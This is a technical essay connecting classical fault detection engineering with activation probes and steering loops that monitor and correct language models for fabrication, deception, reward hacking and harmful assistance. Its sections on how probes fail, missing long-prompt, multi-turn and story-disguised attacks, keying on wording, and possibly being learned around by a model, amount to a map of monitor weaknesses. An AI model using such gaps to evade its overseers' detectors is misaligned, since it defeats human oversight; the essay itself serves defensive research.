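# Detect-then-intervene loops on neural network activations, designed with fault detection engineering

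## What a detect-then-intervene loop is

A detect-then-intervene loop is a safety mechanism that operates on a running neural network. It reads the network's activations, the vectors of numbers computed at each layer, and applies a rule to decide whether something is going wrong. When the rule raises an alarm, the loop edits the activations, makes the model write a passage again, refuses the request, or hands the conversation to another model or a person. The detecting half is already in commercial use. Google runs detectors of this type against misuse in its Gemini language model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them.

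Control engineers have designed loops with the same structure for aircraft and process plants since the 1970s. Their field, fault detection, has definitions and mathematics for most of the steps, and some of both applies to language models. In a language model, a fault is an internal condition that leads to output the designer does not want, such as fabrication, deception or harmful assistance.

### One reply on its way through the loop

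If an AI assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a fault, there are 100 faulty exchanges and 999,900 healthy ones each day. The daily volume and the 1 in 10,000 rate are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The real share of faulty cases, known as the base rate, depends on the product, its users and what its makers count as a fault.

In one of the 100, a user might ask for court decisions on a point of tenancy law. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers computes a new vector of activations for every token. The first sentences are correct, but around the fortieth token the model starts to cite a case that does not exist.

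A small classifier, called a probe, runs alongside the model. At each token, it computes a score between 0 and 1 from the activations of one chosen layer. The score stays near 0.1 for the first forty tokens. It rises above 0.8 during the invented case name and stays there. The loop raises an alarm when the scores meet a set rule, such as three in a row above 0.7. The detection delay is the number of tokens the model writes between the start of the invention and the alarm. If the user is watching the text as it streams, those tokens are already on the screen.

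The software around the model might then delete the last dozen tokens and have the model rewrite them under changed conditions, or it might add a correcting vector to the activations and let the model continue. Deleting tokens changes the text the model continues from, and editing activations affects all the layers above the edit and the processing of later tokens. In both cases, the next activations the probe reads depend partly on the last alarm.

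This feedback distinguishes a loop from a filter on the final output, and it causes much of the difficulty. If the score drops back to 0.1 after the correction, the model may have returned to real cases. It may also still be inventing cases, and the correction may only have moved the activations out of the region that the probe responds to.

### What happens inside the network

Today's large language models are typically transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is often several thousand. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. A layer does its work in two steps: attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. *BitFlipScope* (2025),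 a paper on hardware faults in language models, relies on exactly this property, that both steps contribute by addition:

new *x* = *x* + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts over. There is thus one vector for each token at each layer, which is also how *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) defines an internal representation. (The residual stream has nothing to do with the "residual" of fault detection, which comes up below. The two fields chose the same word independently.)

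The simplest detector is a linear probe. It consists of a weight vector *w*, as long as *x*, and a constant *b*:

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The product *w*·*x* measures how far the activations reach in the direction *w*. The sigmoid function σ maps the sum *w*·*x* + *b* to a score between 0 and 1, so that −2 gives 0.12, 0 gives 0.5 and 2 gives 0.88. Developers fit *w* and *b* on activations from labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, take activations from a layer in the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages *w*·*x* over all the tokens of a prompt. If the score is above a threshold τ, the system runs a countermeasure.

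Probes add little to the cost of running a model because the model has already computed *x*. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same classification. The Sing Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, measured less than 0.5% extra serving cost for a probe that scores every token. The savings matter at a million exchanges a day, when a second language model reading all the traffic could nearly double the bill.

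A steering vector, by contrast, changes the activations from *x* to *x* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of text and subtract one average from the other. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) applies steering to reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits flaws in the way its work is graded. It subtracts α times a "reward-hack direction" from the activations, either at every step or only when a gating score passes a threshold. Steering at every step needs no detector, so only the gated version is a detect-then-intervene loop, and it is about the smallest complete one that can be built.

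A direction *w* that works well for detecting a behaviour is not necessarily a good direction to push back along to correct it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that directions from logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, looked better for detecting a behaviour, while differences between average activations looked better for changing it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a gap between what one can read from activations and what one can correct by steering, and cites evidence of it from several domains.

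### The same loop in control engineering

Engineers call the thing they control the plant, whether it is an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Sensors measure the plant, actuators act on it, and a controller sets the actuators based on the measurements. A supervisor watches for faults and changes the controller when it finds one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the standard loop in fault-tolerant control. It then uses a language model as the supervisor. The model proposes recovery actions for a process plant, and a separate validator checks each one before it is carried out. In a detect-then-intervene loop, the language model is instead the plant, and comparatively simple software supervises it.

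*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the steps in the supervisor's work. Detection establishes whether a fault has occurred, and isolation establishes which one. Estimation measures the fault's size and how it changes over time. Mitigation limits the damage or restores the system's function. Engineers divide mitigation into accommodation, which changes the controller's settings but not the loop's structure, and reconfiguration, which changes the structure, for example by switching to different actuators.

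Isolation matters for a language model because the right remedy depends on the fault. A search of real case law would help with the invented court case, but a user who is getting instructions for an attack should not be given better sources. The Sing Team's probe isolates faults roughly. It gives eight scores for the intent of the user's query, in categories that include cybersecurity, real-world crime, animal abuse and "safe", plus one score for an unsafe response and one for hallucination.

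Much of the early work came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by NASA, Beard (1971) asked how a system could restructure itself after a component fails. In one example, three gyroscopes at right angles measure a spacecraft's rotation. A fourth gyroscope mounted at a slant to all three can cover the loss of any one of them, whereas a fourth aligned with one of the three can replace only that one. To use the slanted gyroscope this way, the system has to identify which gyroscope has failed. Beard proposed the detection filter, which produces an error signal that indicates where the failure is. The thesis proves that for a linear system one can always construct a filter that detects any single failure in the observable part of the dynamics.

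*A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), by Alan Willsky of MIT, covers methods ranging from filters built to be sensitive to particular failures to statistical tests on the difference between a measurement and its prediction. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control* (1975), by Bueno, Chow and colleagues, reports on a NASA flight control project that Willsky led. They simulated failures in a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft and detected large ones almost at once. The longest delay they reported for a lasting shift, as opposed to a momentary jump, was 13 time steps, or 0.4 seconds, for an error of roughly 0.0013 degrees in the angle of attack. They also noted that false alarms matter more in a system that reorganises itself than in one that only lights a warning lamp, because each false alarm changes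 a control system that was working.

The parts of the two loops correspond as follows.

| Engineering part | In an aircraft | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Airframe and engines | The network that generates the text |
| Command input | The pilot's commands | The user's prompt and the system instructions |
| Disturbance | A gust of wind | An unusual but harmless topic, language or format |
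| Sensor | Gyroscope | Software that copies activations from a layer |
| Model of healthy behaviour | Equations of flight | Statistics of activations on healthy text |
| Residual | Measured rotation minus predicted rotation | Departure of the activations, or of the probe score, from its healthy range |
| Detection | The residual crosses a limit | A rule on the probe score raises an alarm |
| Isolation | Which gyroscope has failed | Fabrication, deception or harmful assistance |
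| Actuator | Control surface, reaction jet | Steering, clamping, deletion of tokens |
| Accommodation | New controller settings | A stronger or weaker correction to the same model |
| Reconfiguration | Control with the remaining components | A fallback model or a human |
| Supervisor | Flight computer | The serving software around the network |

### Where the match is imperfect

Classical fault detection needs a model of healthy behaviour. Sheikhi and colleagues give the example of a system with input *u* and output *y* that obeys the equation *y′* + *y* = *u*, where *y′* is the rate of change of *y*. While the system is healthy, *y′* + *y* − *u* is zero for any input, and any other value points to a fault. Nobody can write down such an equation for a language model. The developer knows every weight and can compute every activation exactly, but the weights describe what the network does,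 including its faults. If the model invents a court case, a second copy run on the same text as a reference would invent it too, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault.

The one type of fault that does have a healthy reference is the bit flip, a hardware error that changes a stored weight. *LM-Fix* (2025) detects bit flips by feeding the model a fixed test input and comparing the resulting numbers with those stored from the intact model. With a test input of about 200 tokens, the method caught more than 97% of 500,000 randomly injected single-bit flips in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. This comparison can't detect fabrication or deception, because they occur with the weights unchanged. Sheikhi and colleagues sort fault detection methods into those for perfect models of the system, those for imperfect models, and those for cases where only data are available. Probes belong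 to the third group, so they fit within the discipline, but they lack guarantees like Beard's, which rest on known linear equations.

People may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Engineering definitions leave some room for judgement too (Sheikhi and colleagues define a fault as an "undesirable deviation from the nominal condition"), but an aircraft comes with a specification that defines nominal. For language models, the labels vary between datasets. When the Sing Team merged public safety datasets to train their probe, they found that the sources used different annotation rules, categories and cut-offs for "unsafe". They mapped everything onto their own taxonomy, had several language models re-label the doubtful cases, and discarded examples that did not get a consistent label. That is a sensible way to get clean training data, but real traffic still contains the contested cases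 it removes. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful requests there closely resemble ordinary requests from people who defend computer systems. If two reviewers disagree about such a request, the same alarm is a correct detection for one and a false alarm for the other. The figure of 100 faults in the assistant's 1,000,000 daily exchanges therefore depends on which definition is used.

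Finally, a developer can retrain the plant. Beard allowed for changes in a plant's dynamics, but assumed that they come slowly or in distinct steps with stable stretches between. Fine-tuning can change a language model overnight, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the weights towards preferred answers, to train three models to refuse harmful requests. A well-known jailbreak prompt then succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on average. After further training on a dataset of harmless instructions, it succeeded in 43.6%. They also tested steering vectors extracted before the harmless training, without extracting them again afterwards. Their strongest steering method let through 30.8% of attacks before that training and 60.2% after it. Sensors and actuators calibrated on the old network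 may need recalibration after every update. A developer can also train the model on the alarms themselves, which has no close parallel in aviation, and the model could learn to avoid triggering them while the fault remains.

### How much of the design has reached language models

Published work has adopted many individual parts of the engineering design, but no paper appears to have adopted all of it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reviews ideas from system safety, including the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can override a capable but unverified one. It concludes that how to adapt such ideas to language-model agents "remains an open question".

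*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a theoretical treatment of alarm timing. It treats the start of a hallucination as a change point, where the statistics of a signal shift, and analyzes how many tokens the model generates before a detector reacts. It reports no known earlier work connecting this branch of statistics to hallucination. For interventions, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that popular steering methods amount to proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the current error, and add the integral and derivative terms that industrial controllers normally have. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* applies another standard control method, which computes the best correction from a linear approximation of the system being controlled. Both steering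 papers address how to intervene, but not when an alarm should trigger the intervention.

Some work joins detection to action. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps a running total of evidence for a change, and when the total crosses a threshold, it deletes the last tokens and resumes with altered sampling. This is a full loop, but it reads the model's output scores and recent tokens, not its internal activations. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reads activations and compares no steering, steering on every prompt, steering triggered by a detector, and steering triggered by a perfect detector that knows the true label. It also includes a control that keeps the number of interventions the same but shuffles which prompts receive them. If shuffling worked as well, the detector would be contributing nothing.

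Guan and colleagues got the largest measured benefit among these by simply blocking a model's finished answers whenever a probe raised an alarm. In a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had worn off after harmless fine-tuning, this cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50% to 4.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Blocking a finished answer avoids most of the feedback problem, since the model generates nothing further for the probe to misread. The Sing Team go further towards a running loop. Their probe scores can constrain the choice of the next tokens, and in a medical version they intervene only on the parts of an answer that need it. An engineer would still want a single design that fixes in advance the permitted number of false alarms, the maximum reaction time and the action for each fault, and a demonstration that the loop stays stable once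 its own corrections enter the signal.

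## Turning activations into a fault signal

A gyroscope reading of three degrees per second does not by itself show whether the gyroscope is working, because the correct reading depends on what the pilot has just done. Engineers therefore compare each measurement with the value a healthy aircraft would produce under the same commands. They can take that value from a duplicate gyroscope or compute it from the equations of flight and the other instruments, a method called analytical redundancy.

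*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) splits failure detection into two stages: generating a residual, the difference between measurement and prediction, and using it to decide whether something has failed. Chow and Willsky argued that designers should build a detector's robustness into the residual. In a language model, the first stage has to turn thousands of activations per token into one or a few numbers that change when something goes wrong and otherwise stay steady.

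### Observers and parity relations

Take a linear system with a hidden state *h*, commands *u* and measurements *y*, at time steps *k*:

*h*(*k*+1) = *A* *h*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *C* *h*(*k*)

An observer is a simulation that runs alongside the system, receives the same commands and uses the measurements to correct itself. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, give the standard equations. If the commands reach the measurements only through the hidden state, they come down to:

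*ŷ*(*k*) = *C* *ĥ*(*k*)

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*)

*ĥ*(*k*+1) = *A* *ĥ*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*) + *L* *r*(*k*)

The hats mark estimates, *r* is the residual, and *L* sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate. Each step multiplies the estimation error, *h* − *ĥ*, by *A* − *LC*, so the designer picks an *L* that makes the error decay to zero. After that, *r* reflects only the disturbances, modelling errors and faults that the equations leave out.

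Suppose a water tank loses a tenth of its contents at each step and gains the inflow *u*, so that *A* = 0.9 and *B* = *C* = 1, and let *L* = 0.4. If the level sensor suddenly starts reading 2 units too high, the residual jumps from 0 to 2. It then falls to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 and settles at 0.4, because the observer keeps correcting its estimate towards the false reading. If the tank instead springs a leak of 0.5 units per step, the residual follows a different pattern, falling to −0.5, then −0.75, and settling at −1. A larger *L* would correct a wrong starting estimate faster, but it would also make the estimate follow the false sensor reading more closely, which would shrink the residual.

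The parity-space method gets a residual without estimating the hidden state at all. It stacks several consecutive measurements into one vector *Y* and the commands into *U*, which gives *Y* = *Oh* + *TU*, where *O* and *T* follow from *A*, *B* and *C*. The designer then looks for a matrix *P* with *PO* = 0. Multiplying by *P* removes the unknown *h* and leaves

*r* = *P*(*Y* − *TU*)

For two measurements of the tank, this is *y*(*k*+1) − 0.9*y*(*k*) − *u*(*k*), which is zero as long as the tank and its sensor work. The faulty level sensor produces a residual of 2 for one step and 0.2 from then on. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* shows that parity space is formally related to the Kalman filter, an observer that derives *L* from the statistics of the noise.

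### What a residual has to do

*Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) sets out three requirements for a residual. It should be zero or close to zero while the system is healthy, whatever commands the system receives. It should move clearly away from zero after a fault. Disturbances, such as gusts of wind, should not affect it.

For a linear system, an engineer can check in advance whether such a residual exists. Suppose disturbances enter the measurements through a matrix *G*<sub>d</sub> and the fault enters through a vector *G*<sub>f</sub>. The residual exists if appending *G*<sub>f</sub> to *G*<sub>d</sub> as an extra column raises the matrix's rank, which means the fault affects the measurements in a way that no combination of disturbances could. Having more measurements than independent disturbances is usually enough. No filter removes random noise completely, so noise limits how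 small a detectable fault can be. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, a 2025 paper on nonlinear systems, finds that a residual that must also estimate the fault's size exists under stricter conditions than one that only has to reveal the fault.

Simple detectors tend to fail the demand about disturbances. At the European X-ray Free Electron Laser, a particle accelerator in Germany, the protection system computes one number per pulse for each superconducting cavity, its quality factor. If the number drops about 10% below its running average, the system treats this as a quench, in which part of the cavity wall stops superconducting, and cuts the power. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (Eichler, Branlard and Timm, 2022) describes four other events that trigger the system, including deliberate retuning by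 the operators and glitches in data transfer. The paper's residual uses more of the recorded signals. It is the difference between two independent calculations of the cavity's detuning, which no sensor measures. The difference stays near zero in normal operation, and its shape after an anomaly helps distinguish a quench from other events.

### Telling faults apart

A designer can also build several residuals, each insensitive to different faults, and use the pattern of alarms to identify which fault occurred. Varga treats the faults each residual should ignore as additional disturbances, which reduces the design of each residual to the detection problem already solved.

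*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) builds seven residuals for a simulated pair of connected water tanks. Each residual compares a sensor reading with a small neural network's prediction, and the network's inputs depend on which part of the plant the residual should cover. Four of the seven residuals are enough to tell four faults apart.

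| Residual | Leak in tank one | Blocked outlet of tank two | Faulty level sensor, tank one | Faulty outflow sensor, tank one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow of tank two, predicted from its level | – | alarm | – | – |
| Outflow of tank one, predicted from its level | – | – | alarm | alarm |
| Outflow of tank one, predicted from the inflow | alarm | – | – | alarm |
| Level of tank one, predicted from inflow and outflow | alarm | – | alarm | alarm |

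Each column is the signature of a fault, and no two columns match. When Jung simulated a leak in tank one, both residuals that use the inflow left their normal range and the other two did not, as the table predicts. But another of the seven residuals should have reacted and did not, perhaps because its network was too inaccurate. A missing alarm is therefore weaker evidence than an alarm. Jung used only the residuals that had reacted and looked for the equations they shared. That left two candidates, the water balance of tank one (the correct one) and its outflow sensor.

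Jung trained the networks only on fault-free data, so the method located a leak without any training examples of leaks. However, the predictions hold only for operating conditions that the training data cover.

### Hardware faults leave a true residual

A language model spends most of its computation on matrix products, and these come with analytical redundancy built in. If *C* = *AB*, then adding up each column of *C* must give the same result as adding up the columns of *A* first and multiplying the sums by *B*:

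*R* = **1**ᵀ*C* − (**1**ᵀ*A*)*B* = 0

Here **1** is a column of ones, and *A*, *B* and *C* are now any matrices in the network. With *A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8], the product is *C* = [19 22; 43 50]. The column sums of *C* are (62, 72). Multiplying the column sums of *A*, (4, 6), by *B* gives the same result. If a hardware error flips one bit and turns the 50 into 58, *R* becomes (0, 8), and the nonzero second entry shows that the error is in the second column.

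This residual meets all of Varga's demands almost perfectly. Without a fault, it is zero for any prompt. The only disturbance is rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the check raises an alarm when *R* exceeds a small threshold. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham et al., 2026) compares the checksum with a test that needs less compute, which only checks whether any entry of *C* is too large given the lengths of the rows of *A* and the columns of *B*. The experiments flipped between 1 and 256 bits at a time in the layer outputs of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither check raised an alarm in any fault-free run.

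The lighter test kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults and cut verification overhead by 87%. It kept only 55% on the gate of a mixture-of-experts model, which decides which of several subnetworks processes a token, because a small numerical error can change the gate's decision without making any number implausibly large. Both checks also cover only one multiplication at a time. An error too small to trip either check can still grow in later layers. If corrupted values enter the cache that the model keeps for earlier tokens, the model reuses them for every later token.

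Other methods locate the damage. After its fixed test input reveals a mismatch, *LM-Fix* compares layer outputs with stored ones to find the faulty layer. It identifies the affected columns of the weight matrix, rotates the matrix to identify the rows, and finds where they cross, much as Jung intersects sets of equations. It then solves a system of linear equations to restore the original weights. *BitFlipScope* can work without a clean copy of the model. It scales each block's contribution to the residual stream up and down, by up to 40%, and adds up the resulting changes in the model's loss. It flags a block as the likely fault if scaling it changes the loss far more than scaling a typical block does, so the other blocks serve as the healthy reference.

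None of this bears on fabrication: *R* stays at zero while a model invents a court case.

### Signals for faults in behaviour

For fabrication, deception or harmful assistance, the developer has to approximate "healthy" from data. The four main ways to do this differ in how much the developer must assume about the fault.

A probe is a pattern recogniser that measures how closely activations resemble past examples of a fault, without predicting healthy behaviour. Of the fault signals, the probe score requires the most prior information, because it needs labelled examples of both faulty and healthy activations. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for categories such as harassment and violence.

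A linear probe is very sensitive to shifts along the direction *w* it was fitted to, but it cannot detect shifts at right angles to *w*. If a fault adds a vector *δ* to the activations and *w*·*δ* = 0, the probe's score does not change, however large *δ* is. This matters for broad categories like deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) points to recent evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe trained on one form may cover only a narrow class. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that the successes of deception probes all assume a model that is lying, with an internal representation of the truth that conflicts with its output. Such a probe would have nothing to detect in a model whose representations agree with its harmful output.

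The second signal needs only healthy examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far activations *x* lie from the healthy average μ, in units of the normal variation in each direction:

*D*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the healthy activations, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. The distance can respond to a fault nobody anticipated, provided the fault moves the activations to unusual values.

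This breadth makes the method less sensitive to any particular fault. Suppose healthy activations follow a bell curve in each of 4,000 dimensions. Then *D*² averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. A fault that shifts the activations by ten standard deviations along one direction adds about 100 to *D*², which hardly stands out, whereas a probe aligned with that direction would detect the full shift. The method also needs a lot of healthy text, because the covariance matrix has about 8 million separate entries to estimate. And it responds to anything rare, so a harmless poem in Icelandic may lie further from the average than a fluent but false claim about tenancy law.

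A compromise is to pick one direction *v* and record the normal range of the projection *v*·*x*. Jung sets the range of each residual from the 1% to the 99% quantile of healthy readings, which leaves out the lowest and highest hundredth, and the same works for a projection. The signal is zero when *v*·*x* is inside the range and otherwise equals its distance from the nearest end. Labelled faults can help to choose *v*, but setting the range takes only healthy data. The signal catches unknown faults that move the activations along *v* in either direction, but it also responds to a topic or language that moves them the same way.

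Several such directions could provide signatures like those in the table above, but each adds false alarms. If each direction's range excludes 2% of healthy tokens and the directions are independent, at least one of 100 projections would be out of range on 87% of healthy tokens.

Reconstruction error comes closest to *r* = *y* − *ŷ*. The developer fits a model that compresses healthy activations and expands them again, and takes the difference between the original and the copy:

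*r* = *x* − *x̂*

In the simplest case, healthy activations lie near a flat, lower-dimensional subspace, and *x̂* is the nearest point in it. Li and colleagues build a fault detector for industrial data this way, using the length of *r* to measure distance from healthy behaviour. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input through a bottleneck, can also fit curved shapes. *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* (2022) uses control theory to guide the design of an autoencoder for nonlinear plants. A variant predicts the activations at one token or layer from earlier ones, so *r* is the prediction error.

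Both variants can catch unknown faults that break the usual relations between activations, but both miss faults that preserve them. They also need a model that is accurate on healthy text and inaccurate on everything else. Tillman and Mossing trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector with a few entries from a large dictionary, on activations of GPT-4o. The dictionary had 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active per token. However, they trained the autoencoder on a broad sample of text and used the entries as inputs to a probe. An autoencoder trained on text that contains fabrications may reproduce the activations of a fabrication very well, leaving a small residual where detection needs a large one.

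These geometric arguments establish what each signal can respond to in principle. Only measurement can show how far a real fault in a language model moves the activations.

### Distribution shift as an unmodelled disturbance

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training data. In fault detection, this is a disturbance, a harmless change that moves the signal or hides a fault.

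If the developer knows the direction *g* in which a disturbance pushes the activations, there is an exact remedy for a linear probe. Subtracting from *w* its component along *g* gives

*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g* / *g*·*g*) *g*

so that *w*′·*g* = 0 and the disturbance no longer affects the score. This is Varga's condition in miniature, including the catch. If the fault also lies along *g*, the correction removes the fault from the signal too.

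A developer has thousands of activations per token to use as measurements, but nobody has a list of the disturbances. Tillman and Mossing recommend a different remedy when enough compute is available, which is to append a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the resulting activations. This generalised well and needed fewer labelled examples, but it requires extra computation for every passage.

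### Averages, maxima and long prompts

A designer might overlook prompt length as a disturbance. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts, in which the attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They tested the probes on harmful requests embedded in very large amounts of code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks but only 13.69% of the short ones. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is positive. A 1,000-token prompt containing the request averages +0.1 and triggers the alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages about −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. Tillman and Mossing found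 a similar weakness with a version of GPT-4o. Averaging the activations over a passage did substantially worse than using the last token's activations, which already draw on the whole passage through attention.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average. The benefit is limited because the weights must still sum to one. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens hold 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but 1.6% in the long one. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

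| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention, weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Attention within a rolling window, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |

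Taking the highest score of any token prevents dilution, because harmless text cannot lower a maximum, but it makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each healthy token has a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme score, and tokens are independent, the chance that a healthy prompt contains at least one such score is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. The probe in the fourth row adds up the highest scores from 20 heads, which are separate scoring units that each select their own token. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

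The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within a ten-token window, slides the window along the prompt and takes the highest value. A single stray token affects this score less than it would affect a plain maximum over tokens, and a harmful passage of ten or more tokens can fill a window however long the prompt is. Trained only on short prompts, the probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, missing 1.34% and flagging 1.17%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

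The new design solved the length problem, but others remained. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that develop over several conversation turns and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The figures also depend on the alarm threshold. They all concern prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe can flag a reply while the model is still writing it.

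### A probe that responded to wording

A probe can also fail because the wording of its training examples reveals their labels. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts on several open models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe's accuracy on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, so it missed nearly every harmful prompt.

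To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites into a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. On a separate set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80%.

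A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that the probes relied on wording too. If wording alone separates the two classes, training gives a probe no reason to depend on anything deeper, even if the activations contain it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) offers evidence that activations can contain deeper information, though on a different task, recognising which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were right 79.09% of the time, against about 62% for three classifiers that had only the text.

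The training set should therefore include examples whose wording suggests the wrong label. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their rolling-window probe still flagged 6.71% of such questions in short prompts, about ten times its rate on ordinary short traffic.

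## Setting the alarm threshold and confirming an alarm

The error rates of the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected all depend on the alarm threshold. With a higher threshold, the probe would have flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more attacks. The designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each fault caught, and whether to act on an alarm immediately or check it with a second detector first.

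### The cost-based threshold

Take one exchange with probe score *s*. The likelihood ratio Λ(*s*) is the frequency of that score among faulty exchanges divided by its frequency among healthy ones. If 5% of faulty exchanges and 0.5% of healthy ones score between 0.80 and 0.82, Λ is 10 in that range. Bayes' rule combines Λ with the base rate π to give the odds of a fault:

P(fault | *s*) / P(healthy | *s*) = Λ(*s*) × π / (1 − π)

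Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed fault. An alarm has an expected cost of *C*<sub>F</sub> × P(healthy | *s*), and silence has an expected cost of *C*<sub>M</sub> × P(fault | *s*). The alarm is cheaper when

Λ(*s*) > (*C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>) × (1 − π) / π

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the last factor is 9,999. If a missed fault is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the loop should act when Λ exceeds about 10. An exchange at this threshold has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, because preventing one miss justifies 1,000 false alarms.

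The derivation assumes that the intervention always works. If it works with probability *e*, an alarm on a faulty exchange saves only *e* × *C*<sub>M</sub> on average, and the condition becomes

Λ(*s*) > (*C*<sub>F</sub> / (*e* × *C*<sub>M</sub>)) × (1 − π) / π

A steering vector that corrects half of the faults therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose that healthy and faulty scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the detector catches 80% of faults at a 1% false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is about 10, which is roughly what the cost rule requires for a perfect intervention. Raising the threshold to a ratio of 20 for the half-effective steering vector means the detector catches 74% of faults and flags 0.57% of healthy exchanges.

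The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action. A wrong refusal deprives a user of an answer, while an unnecessary check by a second classifier uses a little computing time. If an unnecessary check does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the check reliably catches the fault, the required ratio falls from 10 to 0.1. The loop should then check even some exchanges whose scores are more common among healthy exchanges than faulty ones. One probe may therefore need a low threshold for a check and a much higher one for a refusal.

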